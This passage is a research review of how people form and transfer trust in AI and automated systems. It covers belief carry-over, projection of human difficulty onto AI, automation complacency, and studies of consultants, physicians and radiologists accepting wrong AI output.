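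Real participants do not pool so completely. In most of the later studies that Lopez and colleagues review, people trusted the faulty part least but also lost some trust in the parts that worked. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes how this research developed. The journal article that followed the first study, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, but with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one unreliable aid, and trust in the reliable aids still fell. False alarms had a stronger effect than missed faults.

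Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked participants to monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted a perfectly reliable one less and also used it less.

Rice and colleagues also tested whether one device's failure would make people lose trust in other devices they knew nothing about. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. That group had less trust in other equipment on the plane, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second study, with 120 people, found the same for a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. A general dislike of automation failures predicted who lost the most trust, but age, sex and education did not.

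Rice and colleagues treat the other devices as unrelated to the failed one, but a passenger could reasonably wonder whether an airline that neglects its oxygen masks also neglects its landing gear. If a common cause such as poor maintenance is plausible, one device's failure is evidence about the others, and some loss of trust is justified.

Lopez and colleagues tried to keep people's trust in each part of a system separate by giving each part its own identity. In their experiment, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. The assistant made no mistakes in the first 12 rounds. In the next 48, it got the living room wrong 40% of the time but made no mistakes in the other rooms. Half of the students heard one voice for the whole house, and half heard a different named voice for each room. They rated their trust in each room's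 automation from 0 to 100 before and after the faulty rounds.

| | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms (average), before | Other rooms (average), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, only trust in the living room changed significantly. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by about 20 points, although the aviation studies suggest it should have fallen. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because a fault in one room coincided with a change in students' trust in the others. But those other rooms had worked perfectly from the start, so a rating of 46 was far too low, and the rise brought trust closer to their actual reliability. The living room's mistakes may have made the other rooms look better by comparison. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often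 students used the automation.

A bad part can therefore lower or raise trust in the good parts. A general-purpose chatbot is like the one-voice house because it handles every task through the same interface. But a chatbot's tasks can have little in common, while the four rooms needed the same kind of work.

### Belief carry-over between different tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured belief carry-over, which is when people use their belief about a system's accuracy on one task as their starting belief for another. They gave 240 American adults, recruited online, what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance to fix its accuracy at 30% for judging whether a sentence was grammatical, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions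 about pictures.

Each participant did all three tasks, ten items at a time, in one of six random orders. Before each task, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next item right. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer it. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and gave a new estimate.

Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. The benchmark was Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In this experiment, it gives the change after each answer as

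change = (f − m) / (n + t)

Here f is 1 if the assistant's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes just before that answer, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest. The term n measures how firmly the person held their starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Biswas and colleagues worked out n by asking participants how far a single correct or incorrect answer would change their belief.

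Suppose someone starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen nine answers. A correct first answer should raise it by 0.4 / 10, to 64%, and a wrong one should lower it by 0.6 / 10, to 54%. Participants moved about half as far as this (0.52 of the prescribed change in the main analysis), so a typical person would move to about 62% or 57%. Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the benchmark relies on people's own estimates of how far they would move, and any errors in those estimates would make their reactions look weaker than they were.

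Participants carried some of their belief in the assistant's skill from one task to the next. For every extra point of belief at the end of one task, their starting belief for the next was 0.296 points higher, so someone who finished a task at 80% would on average start the next about 9 points higher than someone who finished at 50%. Each extra ten points of belief also raised the odds that a participant would leave an item to the assistant by about 20%, while confidence in their own ability lowered those odds.

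AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so accuracy on one task carries some information about accuracy on another. Biswas and colleagues therefore apply too strict a standard when they regard any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rationality. They compare people with a user who resets their expectations completely when the task changes.

How much carry-over is rational depends on how strong that relationship is. If AI systems vary equally in accuracy at both tasks, the rational amount equals the correlation between the two accuracies, by the same straight-line rule that predicts one benchmark score from another. Carry-over of 0.296 would therefore be correct for someone who believed the correlation was about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 is well below Epoch AI's median for pairs of benchmarks, and it is not obviously too high even after some allowance for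 model age. Carry-over up to the real correlation corresponds to true halo, and only the excess is an error.

Carry-over misled people in this experiment. The three accuracies were always 30%, 60% and 90%, so the other two averaged 45% after the best task and 75% after the worst. But participants had no way of knowing this, and no good reason to expect the assistant to be so bad at grammar, since 30% accuracy on a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin. Once Biswas and colleagues adjusted for the previous belief, participants' starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points.

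Some of the 0.296 may also reflect lasting differences between people rather than experience with the previous task. Some people expect more of AI than others do, whatever they have just seen. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. People who expect more will tend to finish one task and start the next with high beliefs, even if they carry nothing over. The main statistical model allows for these differences but may not fully remove their effect. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the estimated carry-over fell to 0.041, which was not statistically significant. That estimate is probably too low. Each participant changed tasks only twice, and someone who happened to start the second task with a high guess would also tend to finish it with a high belief, which biases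 this kind of estimate downwards.

The assistant's actual accuracy gives a better test than belief, because the researchers controlled it and randomised the order of the tasks. When they used accuracy instead, each extra point on one task raised the starting belief for the next by 0.088 points, so participants who came from the 90% task started about 5 points higher than those who came from the 30% task. The carry-over per point of belief must be larger than 0.088, since ten answers move beliefs only part of the way towards the true accuracy. If beliefs moved by 0.4 points for each point of accuracy, the carry-over would be 0.22. Experience with one task seems to have a modest effect on expectations for the next.

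### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference between individual questions. Their human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′. A person who has watched a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but may draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

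These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what work to give a model. An ordinary benchmark has a fixed set of questions. When users choose the questions, a model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the work that consists of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. A better model has a higher t on some questions, but it may also lead people to choose questions that it cannot answer.

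Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both are perfect at arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the weaker model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the stronger model see it succeed at multivariable calculus, assume it can do all mathematics, and give it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong, even though it can answer every question the weaker model can.

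Whether the stronger model is worse overall depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth −c. For one problem of each kind, the weaker model's total is 1 and the stronger model's is 2 − c, so the stronger model is the better choice as long as c is less than 1.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including mathematics, law, literature and reasoning puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate.

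For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used mainly those pairs in later rounds. Its predictions were accurate enough to show that people generalise in consistent ways. But because of this selection, the 18,972 judgements include far more changes of mind than a random sample would.

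Vafa and colleagues then used their predictive model to estimate how well language models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did serious harm they did worse, because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. A user who can tolerate mistakes will try a model on almost anything, so its overall accuracy matters most, while one who can't will ask only questions they feel sure it can answer, so the result depends on whether that confidence is justified.

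This result comes from predicted choices, not from observing people use the models at work. The models are also old. GPT-4, one of the more capable in the comparison, is several generations behind those of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so confidence in them should be justified more often. But their remaining mistakes are still hard to predict from similar cases, as Kelly and colleagues found with families of closely related prompts.

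### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Vafa and colleagues show that people generalise in regular ways. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that this is because people predict an AI system's performance on a task from how hard the task is for humans. They call this human projection, and it has two parts.

The first part is an "ability model" that works well for people taking a test. In this model, each person has a single level of ability and each problem has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. So success on a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability.

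Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 70% and 15%. If the student solves a hard problem, the chance they are strong becomes 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. The same calculation gives the other results.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
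| Success on a hard problem | 80% |
| Success on an easy problem | 58% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 32% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 14% |

The other part of the theory is the projection itself. People use a task's difficulty for humans as a guide to its difficulty for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write this as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0 for someone who does not project at all to 1 for someone who assumes that AI finds the same things difficult as people do. The ability model then leads to the wrong conclusion whenever the two kinds of difficulty differ.

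To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test. They measured a problem's human difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, more than the average person, but human difficulty barely predicted which ones it would fail. It got about a fifth of the problems wrong, whether people found them easy or hard.

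In a new group of participants, 222 then predicted which problems a randomly chosen person would solve, and 911 predicted which ones ChatGPT would solve. When a problem's difficulty for humans rose by 10 points, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person (a slope of −0.65) and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT (−0.32). The correct slope was −1 for a person, by the definition of difficulty, and close to zero for ChatGPT. Participants therefore gave difficulty too little weight when predicting people, probably because they could not judge it exactly, and too much when predicting ChatGPT. They did partly allow for the difference, giving difficulty about half as much weight for ChatGPT as for people.

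Participants also learned from results as the ability model predicts. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail a problem that people found easy than one people found hard, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

### All-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux use this theory to explain why an organisation might give an AI system either all of its work or none. Suppose a manager has one task that people find easy and another that they find hard, and sees the AI beat the human staff at the hard one. A manager who treats ability as a single quantity will conclude that the AI has more of it than the staff and should beat them at the easy task too. By the same reasoning, a manager who sees the AI lose at the easy task will conclude that it must also lose at the hard one. In their mathematical model, a manager who projects human difficulty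 onto the AI never settles on using it for only one task, even when that would be the most profitable choice.

An experiment with 117 participants tested this prediction. Dreyfuss and Raux sorted the mathematics problems into an easy set, on which people were right 78% of the time, and a hard set, on which they were right 23% of the time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, 30 times for each set, and saw the result each time. They then made a final choice for ten more problems from each set.

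The best final choice was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which gives 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. Using the AI for everything gives 13.2, and using people for everything gives about 10.

Roughly half of the participants used an AI presented as human-like, with features such as a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others used the same AI presented as a neutral "black box". With the human-like version, 34% of participants gave everything to the AI and 55% made the best choice. With the black box, 15% gave everything to the AI and 73% made the best choice. The small change to a neutral presentation seems to have made people less likely to assume that the AI, like a clever person, must also be good at easy things.

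But the experiment does not support the strongest version of the theory. Most participants in both groups learned to divide the work correctly, whereas under the model a person who projects would never settle on that division. The mistake also had a fairly small effect, losing people about one answer in twenty. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that the black-box presentation works by reducing projection, but it may also have had a more general effect, such as making people like the AI less or follow its results more closely.

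The participants had advantages that few supervisors have. They saw the correct result after every decision, and the researchers had already sorted the problems into two labelled sets. An office manager has to figure out which kinds of tasks to judge separately, and may not learn for months whether the AI got something right.

### Errors that look unreasonable

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is as useless as advice on which baby food to buy, but it is a much more understandable mistake.

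The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which two users had asked the same question in different words and got answers that parents rated as equally useless, but one answer was more reasonable by human standards. They showed the more reasonable errors to 451 current or expectant parents and the less reasonable ones to 454.

Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more among participants who saw unreasonable errors than among those who saw reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. After reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% after unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the evidence on later use is limited.

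Dreyfuss and Raux consider the harsher reaction to strange errors a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful and a strange error need not mean that Dewey is worse overall. This is persuasive for Dewey but not for every system. A strange error can reveal a fault that a reasonable one does not, and a user who knows nothing else about a chatbot has some reason to worry when it confuses car seats with baby food. For a supervisor, though, strange errors are often less dangerous. A parent will notice advice about the wrong product at once, but may follow advice about the right product that contains a plausible mistake.

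### Do easy errors do more damage to trust than hard ones?

The idea that people lose trust in machines that make easy mistakes predates chatbots. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. For some participants the aid made mistakes on easy trials, and for others it erred only on difficult ones. Those who saw the easy mistakes trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they needed its help most, so they performed worse overall.

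Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to find the same with a generative AI tool but did not. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed at one, three or five of the ten, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

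The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. They would win $0.50 if it produced the diagram they wanted. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid exactly what they think the chance is worth.

More errors led to lower bids, with averages of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that was not statistically significant. But the standard error was about one cent, so difficulty may still have a true effect of two or three cents, which could be as large as the effect of two extra errors.

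In the same experiment, participants did become slightly more pessimistic about how useful AI would be to them after easy errors, though the result was borderline. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this difference by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs confirmation.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance on a tool depends more on how clearly they can see what it does well and badly than on whether it resembles a person. For example, people readily use calculators, which are far better than humans at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation. In the study, the pattern of errors was easy to spot because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity, which put all the errors close together at one end of the series.

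This may explain much of the disagreement with Dreyfuss and Raux. In the mathematics experiment on beliefs, participants saw one result and had to guess the rest, so they relied on what they knew about people. In the adoption experiment, most participants had learned after 60 results that the AI's strengths were different from their own. The ten diagrams provided an amount of evidence between these two, but with an unusually clear pattern. If so, human projection is a default that people use when they have little evidence and at least partly give up when the evidence is plentiful and easy to read.

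Anthis and colleagues' measure of reliance could also hide a real effect. Their participants bid on both simple and complex diagrams. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones. Their average bid might then be the same as that of someone who had seen the opposite pattern. Bids also depended on whether people thought they could write a good description, which has nothing to do with the tool's earlier errors.

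The easy errors may not have been surprising enough, either. The simplest diagrams had three boxes and the most complex had seven, and a person could draw any of them with a little effort. Dreyfuss and Raux's problems ranged from ones that everyone solved to ones that 92% of people got wrong. Dewey's strange answers differed in another way, because they looked like a failure to understand the question at all. An error like that may damage trust even if failing at an easy task does not.

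People may also have become more familiar with AI. Dreyfuss and Raux collected their mathematics data from people and ChatGPT in 2023. By the time of the diagram experiment, more people had probably heard that AI can fail at simple things, and the result for people who rarely follow AI fits this explanation. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of time. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep the tasks the same and vary only how visible the error pattern is, which would help settle the matter.

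Two findings on carry-over suggest that people generalise weakly between distant tasks, though the findings can look contradictory. Vafa and colleagues found that one answer usually does not change people's expectations for an unrelated question. Biswas and colleagues found that ten answers to one task change expectations for another by a few points. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that people generalise much more strongly between tasks that seem to need the same ability, such as mathematics and physics.

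Uneven systems cause the most trouble within such a family of tasks. Suppose the teacher in the earlier example uses the same reasoning to judge an AI system that is excellent at hard problems and unreliable at easy ones. If the teacher has only seen it solve a hard problem, they will put the chance that the system is "strong" at 80% and worry less about the easy work. If they have only seen it fail an easy problem, they will put the chance at 14% and may stop using the system for the hard work it does best. If they have seen both, they will put the chance at 40% and expect the system to solve about 80% of easy problems and 33% of hard ones, and they may be wrong about both.

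## Why reviewers miss errors in work from a reliable system

A reviewer who lets an error through may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and explained it away. These failures need different remedies. An accountant who overlooks a misplaced decimal point in an AI system's report needs a reason to look more closely, but one who sees it and assumes the client supplied the wrong figure has already looked closely enough and drawn the wrong conclusion. Research on overlooked errors began with aircraft cockpits and control rooms, long before people reviewed chatbots' work.

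### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has seemed reliable. Suppose a lawyer reads every clause of the first fifty contracts that an AI system drafts, finds nothing wrong and only skims the rest. Checking less can be sensible, because fully checking nearly perfect work takes time the lawyer could use better elsewhere. It becomes complacency when the lawyer checks less than the system's error rate and the harm from a missed error would justify.

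People show automation bias when they follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. For example, a doctor might accept an AI system's diagnosis of migraine without asking the questions that would have pointed to a stroke. Automation bias can occur on the first day with a new system, whereas complacency usually develops as the system builds up a good record.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, divided the mistakes it causes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the system gave no warning of it, and an error of commission by following the system's recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. If an AI system flags risky clauses in contracts, a lawyer who misses a dangerous clause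 because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission, and a lawyer who deletes a harmless clause because the system flagged it makes an error of commission.

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People with the aid made both kinds of error and did worse at monitoring than people without it. Some followed its wrong recommendations even when instruments that were always accurate contradicted them.

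### Constant reliability and missed faults

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how a system's track record affects the people who supervise it. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored four gauges for faults.

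*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up, which the researchers used with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the automation corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. The experimenters warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed.

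For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 between blocks. Reliability averaged about 72% in both groups, and only its consistency differed.

In the first ten minutes, both groups caught similar numbers of the faults the automation missed. After 40 minutes, the group with the varying automation was catching more than 80% of these faults, while detection in the constant group remained low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

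Parasuraman and his co-workers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and don't revise that view as long as the device behaves consistently. A change in reliability gives them a reason to reconsider. The experiment did not measure what people believed, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

The experiment is evidence against a simpler explanation, that people miss faults because faults are rare. Participants whose automation missed seven faults in every block did not do significantly better than those whose automation missed two. But each subgroup had only six members, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

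The effect appeared only when people had other work to do at the same time. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught faults very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. A reviewer who only checks an AI system's output may therefore stay alert longer than one who also has other duties.

Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the system itself. The share of work that goes out wrong is

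escaped errors = e × (1 − d)

where e is the system's error rate and d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 80% of them, so that 2% of cases go out wrong. A new version makes errors in only 4% of cases, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 30% of them. Now 2.8% go out wrong. The reviewer would have to catch at least half of the errors for the new version to do no worse than the old one.

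### Looking without taking in

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the two lines of research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks attends mostly to the ones that the automation is not handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes them more willing to skip the next check. On this account, complacency need not involve laziness, because the person's attention has gone to other work that also needed it.

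People can also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, an aid misdiagnosed a technical fault, and participants called up all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. Some of them still followed the diagnosis because they hadn't paid attention to the readings in front of them.

A log of which documents a reviewer opened is poor proof that the reviewer checked them. When a reviewer accepts an error, the log also doesn't show whether they overlooked it because they failed to take in the evidence, or understood the evidence and decided that the system must know better.

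### The consultants experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) shows how people's work can suffer when an AI system is good at some of their tasks and bad at others. The experiment tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. The AI was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Current models are far stronger, so the results are a poor guide to what AI gets wrong today, but they are still useful as evidence of how skilled people behaved when a capable system was wrong.

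Senior staff at the firm helped design the tasks, and the consultants' results could affect their bonuses. About half of the consultants, 385 people, invented a new shoe and planned its launch in 18 steps, such as segmenting the market and writing a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had tested these tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them well.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands could grow most. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed what the figures meant. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

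Within each half, one group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it well.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
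| Brand case: how coherent the advice seemed, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did better work, finished more of it and were about 25% faster. On the brand case, about 35% of them on average got the answer wrong, compared with about 16% of those without GPT-4. Guidance on using the AI seems to have made wrong answers more common, although the difference between the GPT-4 groups with and without guidance was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

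The graders, who did not know the correct answer, scored the advice for coherence, judging only how clear and persuasive it was. They gave higher scores to consultants who had used GPT-4, even among those whose answer was wrong. A manager who read only the finished recommendation would probably have found a wrong answer harder to recognise when AI had helped to write it.

*What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) attributes the failures to over-reliance. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the point hidden in the interviews, and the consultants tended to follow it. Over-reliance describes what they did but doesn't explain why. They may have trusted the analysis, found its wording persuasive, or spent time writing instructions for GPT-4 that they would otherwise have spent reading the interviews. Some may also have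 wanted to be done sooner, since they could move on as soon as they finished the case.

The experiment also can't show that success on one kind of task made people trust GPT-4 on another, although readers often take it that way, because no participant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case. Consultants on the brand case may have had a good opinion of GPT-4 from earlier use, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test whether that opinion caused the errors. The 19-point loss is not typical either. It comes from a single case that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong.

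### Wrong answers at every level of difficulty

A supervisor might try to manage an uneven system by letting it do the easy work and checking the hard work closely. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty at which this would be safe in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reworking text such as timetables and lists. They scored each question's difficulty as the percentage of people they expected to fail it. In a separate study, people judged whether the models' answers were right.

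The models did worse as questions became harder for people, but they also failed some of the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found that, in every range of easy questions, the models made some errors and people could not be relied on to spot them. On difficult questions, people often accepted wrong answers as correct.

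The way the models failed had also changed. Older ones often avoided a question, for instance by giving a reply that didn't answer it, while newer ones more often gave a wrong answer that looked sensible. As with the parenting chatbot Dewey, such mistakes are harder to catch than obvious failures.

Wrong answers are also harder to catch on some tasks than on others. One of the anagrams, "ngiotuq", may be hard to solve, but anyone who sees the answer "quoting" can check it letter by letter. Another question asked for the most populous city within 27 kilometres of Toronto. A reviewer who does not already know the answer can check it only by consulting a map and population figures, which amounts to doing the task again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred more to an automated system when its output was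 harder to verify.

The study found evidence that people who simply read an answer and judge it will miss many errors. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, draws a broader conclusion in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution", but the study did not test whether a better way of organising the review would help. The models it tested are also old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. People's difficulty in recognising a wrong answer to a question they can't solve themselves is less likely to have changed, though.

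### Professionals given wrong advice

Medicine offers the most direct tests of whether professionals catch an AI system's errors, because researchers can plant a wrong diagnosis and see who accepts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Their training included ways of evaluating a language model's output, as planned in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025).

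Each physician worked through six fictional cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received advice without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice. Those exposed to the errors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their leading diagnosis was correct 18.3 percentage points less often.

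The average gap of 11.6 points understates the effect on the cases that contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. If the advice also affected only the 70% who consulted it, the gap for them on those three cases was about 33 points.

But wrong advice may not have caused all of that gap. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its score, and no group worked without AI to show how physicians would have scored unaided. Other research makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues,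 in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A newer experiment used errors an AI system made by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

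Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 correct ones, mostly when the evidence looked good. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

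These physicians read the sources, but they were checking whether a source agreed with CORA. This is easier than checking whether CORA was right about the patient, which even an accurate citation may not settle.

The experiment does not prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and errors that come with plausible sources may be harder to detect even without the citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may also have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 48 relevant decisions.

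None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a freely available model well below the current best. The choice of model matters less for planted errors, because the researchers decided the advice themselves. The frequency of errors is a more serious difference from real practice. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial came with bad advice, whereas a physician who uses a good system may see dozens of sound diagnoses before a wrong one. The research on complacency suggests that the rare error would be easier to miss. But physicians have more reason to be careful with a real patient than with a fictional one.

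*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial did not plant errors, and if the chatbot's assessments were mostly sound, they would often have matched what the physicians would have written anyway. The trial therefore can't show how many wrong assessments the physicians would have caught.

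### Does expertise protect a reviewer?

Expertise in the subject seems to help reviewers, but not enough to protect them from missing errors. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

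| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases. An employer who measured staff only on cases the AI got right would conclude that a cheaper, less experienced reviewer was just as good.

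As the review warns, these figures should not be applied to everyday practice, since the AI product did not exist. The experiment also had no group that skipped the ten correct suggestions at the start, so it does not show how much of the deference came from the system's good record. The advantage of experience also appears in research cited by *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often than others did.

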